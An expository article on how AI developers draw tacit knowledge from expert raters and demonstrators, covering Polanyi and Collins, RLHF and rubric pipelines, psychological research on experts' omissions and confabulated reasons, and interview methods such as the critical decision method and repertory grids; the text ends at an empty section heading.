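# Eliciting tacit expert knowledge from human raters and demonstrators for AI training

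## What tacit knowledge is and how human data trains AI systems

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in skilled work but cannot fully put into words. Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes Alice Chiao, a physician with about twenty years in the field who now also grades and corrects the medical answers of AI chatbots. Chiao told CNN that experience brings a "gut feeling", which comes from sitting with a patient and seeing something beyond the history, the lab values and the spoken words. She can say when the feeling comes, but she describes what she sees only as "something". Gold does not report how often the feeling is right, so Chiao's account is evidence of what such knowledge is like to have, but not much evidence of its accuracy. Face recognition is a similar skill that hardly anyone doubts. Most people can pick an acquaintance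 out of a crowd but cannot say which proportions of the eyes, nose and mouth they used.

This matters to AI developers because they train their systems on what people like Chiao write, demonstrate, choose and score. Elicitation is any procedure that puts a person's knowledge into a form that other people or machines can use. How well a procedure works with Chiao depends a good deal on why she cannot state what she knows.

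### Polanyi's claim and Collins's three kinds

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born British chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He held that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, since a person who reads a rule still has to understand it and see where it applies. His best-known illustration, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is the bicycle. A rider stays upright by steering along a curve whose curvature, for a given angle of unbalance, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Very few cyclists know this, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

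The economist David Autor named the claim "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014 and used it to explain why some jobs had resisted automation. A conventional programmer has to write down every step, so a task can't be programmed if nobody can state its steps. Machine learning loosens that constraint because a system can learn a regularity from examples without anyone stating it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, first learned from records of strong human players' moves, without the players having to explain them. It then improved by playing against itself, using the result of each game as its score. Most professional work has neither a complete record of what the expert did nor an undisputed measure of the result.

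In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops it from being explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but hasn't been. The expert may be keeping it secret, may not realise that the listener lacks it, or may never have noticed it herself. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine but could not get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, who worked on its software, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. After a period of imitating him, she noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it, and she could then describe the movement to others. The engineers needed another year of trials, and added ribs inside the dough case, before a prototype could reproduce the twist. It is disputed how much of the baker's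 skill the machine captured. Ribeiro and Collins argued in *The Bread-Making Machine* (2007) that it reproduces a few fixed movements and that the people around it supply the rest of what a baker knows.

Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body and the brain. Cycling is the standard example. Polanyi's formula shows that a scientist can write such knowledge down, but a rider cannot use the formula because she would fall over before she finished the calculation. Collins attributes this only to the limits of human speed. On a small asteroid with almost no gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that a rider could work through the instructions as she went. A machine that calculates fast enough can already follow the instructions in time on Earth.

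Collective tacit knowledge is held by a social group. Cyclists need it to ride in traffic, because they have to know what a driver's glance means in that city, and people need it to speak a language as its speakers currently do. People acquire this knowledge by living among those who have it, and Collins held that nobody knows how to make it explicit, even in principle. Humour seems to be an example. Gold reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI, hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write jokes and grading criteria intended to make a model funnier. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told her that people disagree about what is funny and that the work needed experts who know how humour varies from place to place.

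So people could in principle write down all relational knowledge, one item at a time, and could describe somatic knowledge scientifically, though not as usable advice. Collective knowledge is harder to write down. Collins was writing before large language models, which absorb an enormous amount of what societies have written and might pick up collective knowledge from that text without anyone stating it. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that a computer would have to take part in human society first. A single expert's skill usually mixes these kinds of knowledge. Chiao could probably name some of what she sees in a patient if someone asked her the right question, but some of it is trained perception, and some is knowledge of how people in a particular community show or hide pain.

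### The routes from people to a trained system

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then use more deliberate human data to shape what it does. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose three-stage procedure set the pattern for this second phase. OpenAI worked with about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test and not for expertise in any profession.

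In the first, the contractors acted as demonstrators. They read a user's request and wrote the answer that a good assistant would give. Each answer is a demonstration, a recorded example of a person doing the task. The training set held roughly 13,000 requests. OpenAI then adjusted its existing model, GPT-3, to better predict the demonstrators' answers word by word, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

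In the second stage, the contractors worked as raters, ranking four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference comparisons, each a choice of the better of two outputs with no reason required. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a number that should be higher for answers raters would prefer.

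The third stage needed no new human judgments. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

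The difference between the first two stages matters a great deal for tacit knowledge. A demonstration captures the expert's finished work, including choices she could not defend, but not her discarded drafts or her reasons. A single comparison provides at most one bit of information, but that bit can come from a judgment the expert cannot put into words. Chiao told CNN that she sometimes reads a model's answer and thinks it could be misleading or alarmist. She can mark the answer down before she has worked out a rule for what alarms people.

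Two further routes have become prominent since InstructGPT. One is the rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to score an output. Suppose a doctor writes three criteria for answers to a question about chest pain: 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking when the pain began, and minus 5 for recommending a drug dose without knowing the user's other medicines. An answer that only mentions the ambulance and recommends a dose earns 5 points out of a possible 13. Experts can do the scoring themselves, and Gold describes Mercor's experts doing so with rubrics they wrote after consulting colleagues. A second language model can also do it, deciding whether each answer meets each criterion. The model can then use the doctor's list to score a hundred thousand answers that she never sees, but an answer earns nothing for a quality she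 did not think to list.

The other route is to check answers automatically. A program runs the model's code to see whether it works, or compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and the result serves as the reward. People supply the problems, solutions and tests, but don't have to judge each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on these checks, without first training it on demonstrations. In January 2025 it reported that the model's score on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training.

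Success with checks helps explain the current demand for rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, traces this demand to a fear in the industry that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on ratings were good at sounding clever but still too unreliable for real work. Software was the exception, because a model could try repeatedly and be tested on whether its code ran. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write strict criteria for good work in their fields. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody also argues that laboratories need rubrics more than raw text, though his view calls for some caution because he sells rubrics.

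AI training projects still use the older methods of collecting demonstrations and ratings. A copywriter whom 凤凰网 calls Katya joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours and produced both a demonstration and a rubric. Her next project was closer to rating, as she assessed real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

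### Who supplies expert data

Brokers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit experts and sell their work to AI developers. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The experts in demand include litigators, doctors, air traffic controllers and improv actors, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Cardiologists design complex cases, review AI-written reports and rank the system's answers, according to an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, summarised in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Experts often write a problem hard enough that the model gets it wrong and then correct the answer, as Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* explains. CBS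 News gives Mercor's average pay as $105 an hour, with up to $350 for psychiatry and $50 for generalists who look for errors in AI search results. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to Bloomberg, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. These are mostly advertised rates at the top of the market. Dagens PS puts the average for all AI trainers at $31, based on salary data compiled by Mercor itself, and Posada found Scale AI's platform Outlier offering up to $180 to doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Antonio Casilli, a professor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, doubts that the well-paid experts do more than a small part of the work, according to Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp AI chi tiền mua chất xám của bác sĩ*.

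### Omission and distortion

Expert knowledge can fail to reach the trained system because it never enters the data (omission) or because something else enters in its place (distortion).

Chiao draws on real cases from her own practice when she trains models. If she types one up, she includes the history, the lab values and the patient's words, but most likely omits the look of the patient, which she says is where the feeling comes from. If she has to justify her decision in writing, she may sincerely give a sound textbook reason that played no part in it, and there is good evidence that experts do misreport in this way. The system then learns a distorted account of her decision. Ratings can also distort what the system learns. A rater who cannot check whether an answer is true may go by how fluent and confident it sounds. The reward model then learns to score fluent answers higher, and training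 produces more of them. The clever-sounding, unreliable chatbots in 凤凰网's account fit that pattern, though the account includes no measurement that would separate this cause from others.

Working conditions can contribute to both failures. CBS News reports that experts sign non-disclosure agreements and often do not know which developer they are working for. Nobody told Katya what her project was for. An expert who does not know who will read an answer has to either guess or leave out whatever depends on the reader.

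Omitting a cue from the data can also distort what a model learns about the cues that remain. Suppose a doctor's level of worry about a patient is y = ax + bz, where x is the patient's age, z is how ill the patient looks, and a and b are the weights she gives them. The record contains x and y but not z. A model that fits y to x alone by least squares will give age a weight of a + bd, where d is the slope of z on x, or how much more ill patients tend to look per extra year of age. If looks are unrelated to age, d is zero and the model recovers the right weight for age, though its predictions are less precise without z. If older patients tend to look more ill, the model attributes part of the effect of looks to age. With a = 1, b = 2 and d = 0.5, it gives age a weight of 2, twice the doctor's. Its predictions will be reasonable for patients who resemble those in the record, but it will overestimate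 her worry in a clinic full of healthy eighty-year-olds.

Omission and distortion also need different remedies. A developer can address an omission by collecting a new kind of data, such as a photograph of the patient or a better interview with the doctor. Collecting more of the same data does not correct a distortion. If a thousand raters all prefer confident prose, their ratings will only train the reward model to match that preference more precisely, and testing the system against the same raters' scores will not reveal the problem.

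## What experts leave out or misreport when asked to explain

When a cue is missing from the data, the obvious remedy is to ask the expert about it. AI researchers first did this in the 1970s and 1980s to build expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. They questioned physicians and turned the answers into several hundred if-then rules. One rule is roughly as follows: if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection, the culture came from a normally sterile site and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

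MYCIN's rules worked well within their narrow field. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatment recommendations for ten meningitis patients and found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. But extracting the rules was slow, a problem that Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this research, called the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck wrote that an expert who saw his rules written down tended to agree that a rule was true, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients would know it wasn't. Each exception required another rule, and the special cases could run into the thousands.

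Expert systems were limited by the interviews used to build them, as well as by other problems such as the difficulty of maintaining thousands of interacting rules. Psychologists were studying the limits of such interviews over the same years. Experts skip steps that have become automatic, and they give plausible reasons that were not the real ones. In some tasks, explaining a judgment also changes it.

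### Steps that experts skip

A surgeon who has done an operation hundreds of times no longer consciously decides where to put her fingers. When she describes the operation, she has no memory of making that decision, and she usually doesn't notice that she has left it out.

Maura Sullivan and her colleagues measured how much experts leave out when they teach in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). They filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then put three other surgeons through a cognitive task analysis, which uses structured interviews or observation to find the decisions and cues behind skilled work. This produced a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, made up of 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. A step counted as omitted if it did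 not appear in a teacher's transcript. On average, the teachers omitted 71% of the knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. Prompting in later interviews raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%.

The figure for decisions is weakly supported. Three teachers each had five decisions to describe, and together they left out 11 of the 15. Even if those were 15 independent observations, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 89%. The method also counts a step as forgotten when a teacher does the operation differently from the surgeons the list is based on.

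Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found a similar number for another emergency procedure, inserting a temporary tube to carry blood past a damaged section of the main artery in the thigh. Four trauma surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids, and one, picked at random, went through a cognitive task analysis. The surgeons who described it from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. In this study, omissions were counted against a list of steps from a single surgeon's interview, which an eleventh surgeon approved. Several of the same researchers worked on both studies, so the two counts are not fully independent.

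Other writers have turned these results into a general fact about experts. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, for example, states that teaching clinicians recall "only about 30%" of their automated decisions and strategies, whatever the procedure. In a 2007 review, the education researcher David Feldon described an experiment outside surgery, in which Chao and Salvendy (1994) recorded six expert programmers working on difficult problems and then asked them to explain what they had done. No programmer could report more than 41% of their actions in diagnosing a fault, 53% in debugging or 29% in interpreting a program. This is better evidence than the surgical counts in one respect, because each programmer's account was compared with their own recorded behaviour.

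Experts in both fields left out a great deal, but the share varied by task. The 70% figure fits decisions in two surgical procedures and one of the three programming tasks, but it is too high for surgeons' actions and for debugging. The percentage also depends on how finely the researcher divides the task. If an expert omits a decision, a researcher who splits it into three will count three omissions instead of one. None of these studies covers lawyers writing ideal answers or doctors writing criteria for a chatbot, and there is no good reason to apply the figure to that work.

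Counting the steps that experts leave out also doesn't show whether those steps matter. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, which compared written guides for tutors responding to a young pupil's mistake in mathematics. Earlier researchers had drawn up one of the guides, a list of three steps, from interviews with expert tutors. The language model GPT-4o wrote another after reading real tutoring conversations that included both novices' and experts' replies. Novices who trained with GPT-4o's guide came closer to the experts' scores than novices who trained with the interview guide. Cho and colleagues traced the advantage to how experts communicate a response, which suggests that the interviews had missed much of the phrasing and tone. GPT-4o also scored the replies, however, and might favour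 those that followed its own advice, so the researchers had experienced tutors score a sample as a check.

### Plausible reasons that were not the real ones

In 1983, Paul Johnson, who studied medical diagnosis to build expert systems, described a professor of medicine who did not diagnose patients the way he taught his students to. When Johnson pointed this out, the professor said he knew, but that he had no idea how he made a diagnosis. He had to teach something, he said, so he thought up plausible methods and hoped the students could make them effective.

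That professor was unusual in knowing what he was doing. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people commonly invent explanations in this way while believing that they are remembering. In their most famous experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best in quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when giving reasons for their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

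Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by consulting a general theory about what makes people choose things. If the real cause is noticeable and fits the theory, the explanation will be correct. For example, a shopper who passes over a torn pair of stockings for an undamaged one will correctly give the tear as the reason. But a pair's position does not fit anyone's theory of what makes stockings good, so shoppers never mention it.

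Another of their experiments is closer to an AI rater's work because it involved judging a piece of writing. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full extract, and others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. The cuts did not detectably change the emotional impact that students reported, which moved by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passage were shown it afterwards, and they predicted almost exactly the effect that the others claimed to have felt. An outsider with the same general theory could therefore have supplied everything in the readers' reports.

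Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which would make the results a poor guide to how often people misreport. They added that they chose badly, because most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also disputes what the stockings experiment tests, arguing that critics of introspection have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper could be right that she compared the knit of each pair and settled on the last, and still not know why the last one looked better. No single shopper could have seen the position effect, since it appears only in the tally of 52 choices. This argument may well justify treating introspection as a source of knowledge about one's own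 thoughts, but it does not help a developer much, because the developer wants to know which features of an answer cause a high rating.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent work on consciousness, yet no experimental programme had followed it up. They had begun one themselves. In an experiment published in 2005, they showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps. They explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and a few cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

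People can explain some kinds of choice much more accurately. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people choosing between rental homes or films could often say quite accurately how much weight they had given to each attribute. But the researchers had listed all nine attributes, so participants didn't have to identify any cues themselves. A doctor who responds to the way a patient looks has no such list. Her explanations are probably right more often than a shopper's because her medical training gives her better theories. That training also makes her wrong explanations harder to spot, since they will be medically sound even when they don't describe how she made the judgment.

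### When explaining changes the judgment

The students in the *Rabbit, Run* experiment gave wrong reports, but they gave them after recording their reactions. Explaining first can change the reaction itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had rated from very good to very poor. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the rest wrote down why they had chosen their university subject. Among students who had not analysed the jams, ratings correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings. Among those who had, the correlation was only 0.11.

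Wilson and Schooler argue that this happens because some qualities of a jam are easier to name than others. A student asked for reasons may write that a jam is chunky and then give chunkiness weight in her rating, even though it had little to do with her first reaction. In a second study, with 243 students choosing university courses, analysing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion. So did evaluating every attribute of every course, which tended to make the courses seem more alike.

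Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, but researchers have also measured how satisfied people are with their choices later. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with the poster some weeks later. The researchers did not conclude that reflection is bad in general, and they allowed that an attitude someone has thought about might be better informed.

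The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives more reasons to be cautious about the jam study. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have struggled to remember which was which. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, but five people are too few to prove much. Students may also have made their ratings match their reasons because they expected someone to check. The expert tasters had themselves scored the jams on a long list of sensory qualities, and this analysis evidently did not ruin their judgment, since their ratings were the standard for judging the students.

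The evidence is firmer for verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing something one has seen can make it harder to recognise. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on another task, some wrote a description of the robber while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who wrote a description were 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up. Later studies found smaller effects, and 31 laboratories published a joint attempt to repeat the experiment, the *Registered Replication Report* (2014).

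Because of an error in the protocol, the laboratories first ran the tasks in the wrong order. Participants described the robber immediately after the video and saw the line-up only after the 20-minute task. Describing him lowered their accuracy at the line-up by 4 points. When the laboratories restored the original order, with the description after the delay and shortly before the line-up, describing him lowered accuracy by 16 points. Zwaan (2014), a member of one of the participating groups, points out in *Verbal overshadowing* that the memory was now older when people described it and the line-up followed sooner. Either change could explain the larger effect. Zwaan had expected the replication to fail. His own laboratory found no clear effect. In the first round no other laboratory did either, and the 4-point effect became visible only when the researchers pooled the results.

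A small study of wine tasting suggests how this effect might carry over from recognising strangers to professional expertise. Joseph Melcher and Schooler reported in 1996 that describing a wine impaired later recognition of it in untrained people who drank wine regularly, but not in novices or trained tasters. The regular drinkers could taste more than they could describe. Many skilled workers probably also have a tacit part of their work that they can do better than they can explain.

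### Ericsson and Simon's reply

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that problems with verbal reports came from what researchers had been asking for. According to their theory, people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say "four times six, twenty-four, carry the two" as she goes, because she would have thought those words anyway. If she is picturing a shape, she has to find words for it, which slows her down but should not change the course of her thinking. If she is asked for reasons, she has to search her memory and draw inferences that the task didn't require, which may impair both her answer and her later thinking.

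This is why a proper think-aloud experimenter does little more than remind the participant to keep talking. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, by contrast, had to name the cause of a choice they had already made. The theory also explains why experts skip steps. They cannot report an automatic step, even if the researcher asks immediately, because it never comes to their attention.

Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the central claim in a 2011 meta-analysis. It covered 94 comparisons between people who talked during a task and people who did it in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud made no measurable difference to how well people performed (r = −0.03). Describing or explaining their thoughts did change performance, as the theory predicts, but on average it helped. Every form of talking tended to slow people down.

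The meta-analysis shows that thinking aloud does not harm performance, but not that the resulting transcript is complete. A shopper who had thought aloud over the stockings would presumably still have chosen the pair on the right and talked about the knit and the sheerness, without mentioning the pair's position, which was the real cause of the choice.

Differences between the tasks probably account for much of the apparent conflict between the jam study and the improvement from explaining found in the meta-analysis. Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis used puzzles and reasoning problems, which have correct answers and, unlike liking a jam, steps to work through. A person who has to explain a move is likely to plan it more carefully.

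### Asking raters to justify their choices

Suppose a doctor compares two chatbot answers, prefers the second and writes that the first recommends ten times the safe dose. A colleague can check the dose, so the comment is useful even if it wasn't why she preferred the second answer. If she writes that the second answer has a more reassuring tone, she is making a claim about what caused her own reaction, a kind of claim people get wrong. The developer can test it by changing only the tone and showing the pair to other doctors, much as Nisbett and Wilson cut passages from Updike. Without such a test, it would be a mistake to train a model on her reason as if it recorded how she decided.

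The developer should also record the doctor's choice before asking for her reason, so that explaining the choice cannot change it. Explaining might still affect her later choices, since a doctor who has written "reassuring tone" forty times may begin to look for it.

Requiring raters to give reasons stops them from clicking through the task at random. On work that consists of reasoning, such as finding an error in a proof or a contract, explaining first may well improve their judgment. The requirement is riskiest when an expert was hired for an impression she can't put into words. If she has to defend every score, she may start scoring the qualities that are easiest to defend, and the reward model will learn those instead.

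None of these experiments used professional AI raters, so the size of that risk is unknown. A developer could measure it by randomly assigning half of a group of cardiologists to give reasons before scoring a set of answers about real cases, while the other half scores them without giving reasons. Comparing the scores with the patients' later outcomes would show which group had judged better.

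## Interview methods that draw out more of what experts know

If people can report what they were attending to but often not what caused their judgment, an interviewer does better to ask what the expert saw, expected and did next on a particular occasion. Most forms of cognitive task analysis work this way. An expert asked "How do you do it?" may answer as she would to a class of students, but she would find it harder to answer a question about last Tuesday's patient from a textbook.

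### Asking about one incident

The best known of these interviews is the critical decision method. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in a US Army project on fire commanders, according to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The commanders rarely compared options. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes one who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the usual harness, saw that it would not work, and rejected a second standard device. Then he thought of a ladder belt and pictured it in use before ordering it. An interviewer who asked how he had weighed the harness against the belt would have assumed a comparison he never made.

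The interview starts with choosing an incident, usually from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. The expert tells the story once while the interviewer tries not to interrupt. Together they then lay out a timeline, often with a map, and go through the events again. The interviewer asks what the expert had noticed at each point where her understanding of the situation changed. Where she could have acted differently, the interviewer asks what the alternatives were, including ones only a less experienced person would have chosen, and why she did not take them.

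Different questions bring out different kinds of knowledge. When Klein's team asked about cues, firefighters mentioned the colour of smoke as a sign of how hot a fire was. When asked about similar past events, one commander recalled a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. He had ordered a crowd to move back because of that memory. The interviewer may also ask what would have happened if the expert had done nothing, because the answer shows what she was expecting.

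Beth Crandall, a colleague of Klein's, used the method with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who sometimes recognise a serious infection in a premature baby before laboratory tests detect it. When she asked how they knew, they said it was intuition or experience, but they described what they had seen once she asked about particular babies. In one case that Klein later retold, a trainee had noticed that a baby was sleepy, its heel prick was still bleeding a little and its temperature had dipped several times. She had turned up the incubator. An experienced nurse walking past saw that the baby's colour was slightly off and its belly slightly rounded, put these signs together with the others, and called a doctor, who started antibiotics. Tests later confirmed the infection.

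The general question produced one word. Asking about cues brings out the baby's colour, belly and heel. Asking what had changed brings out the falling temperature, which looked harmless at any single reading. Asking what a less experienced nurse would have done brings out the mistake of treating the temperature as a problem with the incubator. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of such studies, likewise found that nurses follow patterns of early and ambiguous cues and keep comparing the patient's present state with the previous one. A nurse asked to name the sign of infection would have no good answer, because she doesn't rely on a single sign.

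Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993 that more than a third of the cues their nurses described were missing from the medical and nursing literature. This is good evidence that the interviews reached knowledge nobody had written down, but weaker evidence that all the cues are reliable. People tend to remember the times when they were right, and interviews about those times cannot show how often a healthy baby has the same cue, such as a rounded belly. Interviewing less experienced people too is a partial remedy, since a cue that everyone mentions is unlikely to be what makes the experts better. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) reports interviews with 14 experienced nurses, whom their managers had nominated as experts in assessing patients, and five nurses with one to three years in neonatal intensive care.

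The critical decision method also works for slower decisions. For *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, a researcher asked ten specialists to describe a recent patient who had been difficult to diagnose or treat. But the method takes a skilled interviewer, and Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that the analysis is "largely inferential". It also relies on memory. Their impression from their interviews was that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year, but they did not test this against recordings.

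Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published a simpler version, applied cognitive task analysis, in 1998 for people without training in psychology. It has three interviews. The expert first divides the task into three to six broad steps and says which of them need difficult judgments. The interviewer then works through a standard list of things experts tend to do better than novices, such as noticing anomalies or improvising, and asks for an example of each from the expert's work. Finally, the expert talks through a simulated case, saying at each important event what she would do, what she thinks is going on, which cues led her to think so, and what a novice would get wrong. The results go into a table of difficult judgments, with the cues and common errors for each. In Militello and Hutton's evaluation, newly trained interviewers found the method easy to use, and experts in the field judged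 the resulting material accurate and important for training.

### Asking how cases differ

An expert who cannot describe what makes a good answer may still be able to say how two answers differ. The repertory grid, which the American psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955 for psychotherapy, uses such comparisons. Suppose a doctor is reviewing ten chatbot answers about chest pain. The interviewer picks three and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The doctor says that two tell the reader what to do now, while the third leaves the reader to work it out. That contrast becomes a scale from 1 to 5, and she scores all ten answers on it. The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three until the doctor has no new contrasts to offer.

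With six scales, the finished grid holds 60 scores. If two answers have the same score on every scale but the doctor prefers one of them, she must be responding to something the grid lacks. The interviewer can show her the two answers side by side and ask what it is. Even if she can't say, the interviewer knows that the grid is incomplete and which pair of answers to study.

Ripple-down rules require even less from experts. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen developed them in Australia in the late 1980s, after work on an expert system that wrote comments on thyroid tests. Over four years of use, the number of rules in that system had to roughly double to raise the share of comments that experts accepted from 96% to 99.7%. Compton and Jansen noticed that experts who supplied a rule were justifying their conclusion rather than describing how they had reached it, and that the justification depended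 on which other conclusion somebody had in mind.

They therefore designed a system that asks experts only to justify a conclusion in the context of a particular case. Suppose the system has a rule that a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone suggests an underactive thyroid. A new patient has a high level but already takes thyroid hormone, so the expert rejects the system's comment and writes that the dose may be too low. The system shows her the earlier patient for whom she made the rule and lists how the two patients differ, and she selects "takes thyroid hormone". The system adds her choice as an exception, which it checks only when the original rule applies. The earlier patient still gets the original comment, and nobody has to check how the new rule interacts with hundreds of others. Pathologists at a Sydney hospital built up about 2,000 rules this way during routine work, spending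 a few minutes on each.

This works even though experts' reasons are unreliable, because a reason only has to separate two cases correctly, even if it played no part in the expert's judgment. But the expert can choose only from differences in the record. If a baby's colour was not recorded, the nurse cannot select it, and she may settle for a recorded difference that happens to fit.

Machine learning teams arrived at similar questions independently. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, interviewed four data scientists about how they learned from specialists. One, who was building a legal model, had found that experts' explanations relied too much on background knowledge to be usable. The data scientist instead asked the experts to make the smallest edit to a document that would change the model's label, then discussed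 with them why that edit mattered.

Park and colleagues built a tool called Ziva that collected this kind of knowledge without a meeting. An expert first defined the main concepts in a set of texts, then labelled some examples and justified each label in one of five ways. The expert could pick out keywords, simplify the text while keeping its label, alter it so that the label changed, or use either of two methods to link words in the text to the concepts. Data scientists could then consult the stored concepts and justifications or turn them into rules. In the trials, 12 people in a laboratory and 88 online workers acted as experts on restaurant reviews. Participants felt most successful when picking keywords, but they also found it more stressful. Seven data scientists who looked at the results thought the results would help. The trials don't show how Ziva would work for a specialist such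 as a lawyer, because almost anyone can explain why a restaurant review is negative.

### The measured gain

The main quantitative evidence on cognitive task analysis comes from training people. A meta-analysis compared courses based on cognitive task analysis with courses based on other sources, such as experts' free descriptions. Trainees in the courses based on cognitive task analysis did better by 0.87 standard deviations on average (Hedges's g = 0.871). If scores follow a normal curve, the average trainee in those courses would outperform about 81% of trainees in the others. A gain this large suggests that the steps experts omit from free descriptions matter, which can't be learned just by counting them.

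The estimate comes from a small number of studies, and the gain varied substantially with the method and the type of training. A team that has spent weeks interviewing experts may also design a better course in other ways, which could explain part of the gain. The learners were people, who can fill gaps in an instruction with common sense, so we should not expect the same gain from a language model trained on the interview results.

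Structure doesn't remove the basic limit on interviews either. Cho and colleagues point out that interviews depend on what experts can put into words, and in their tutoring experiment the interview guide did worse than GPT-4o's guide.

### Interviews run by language models

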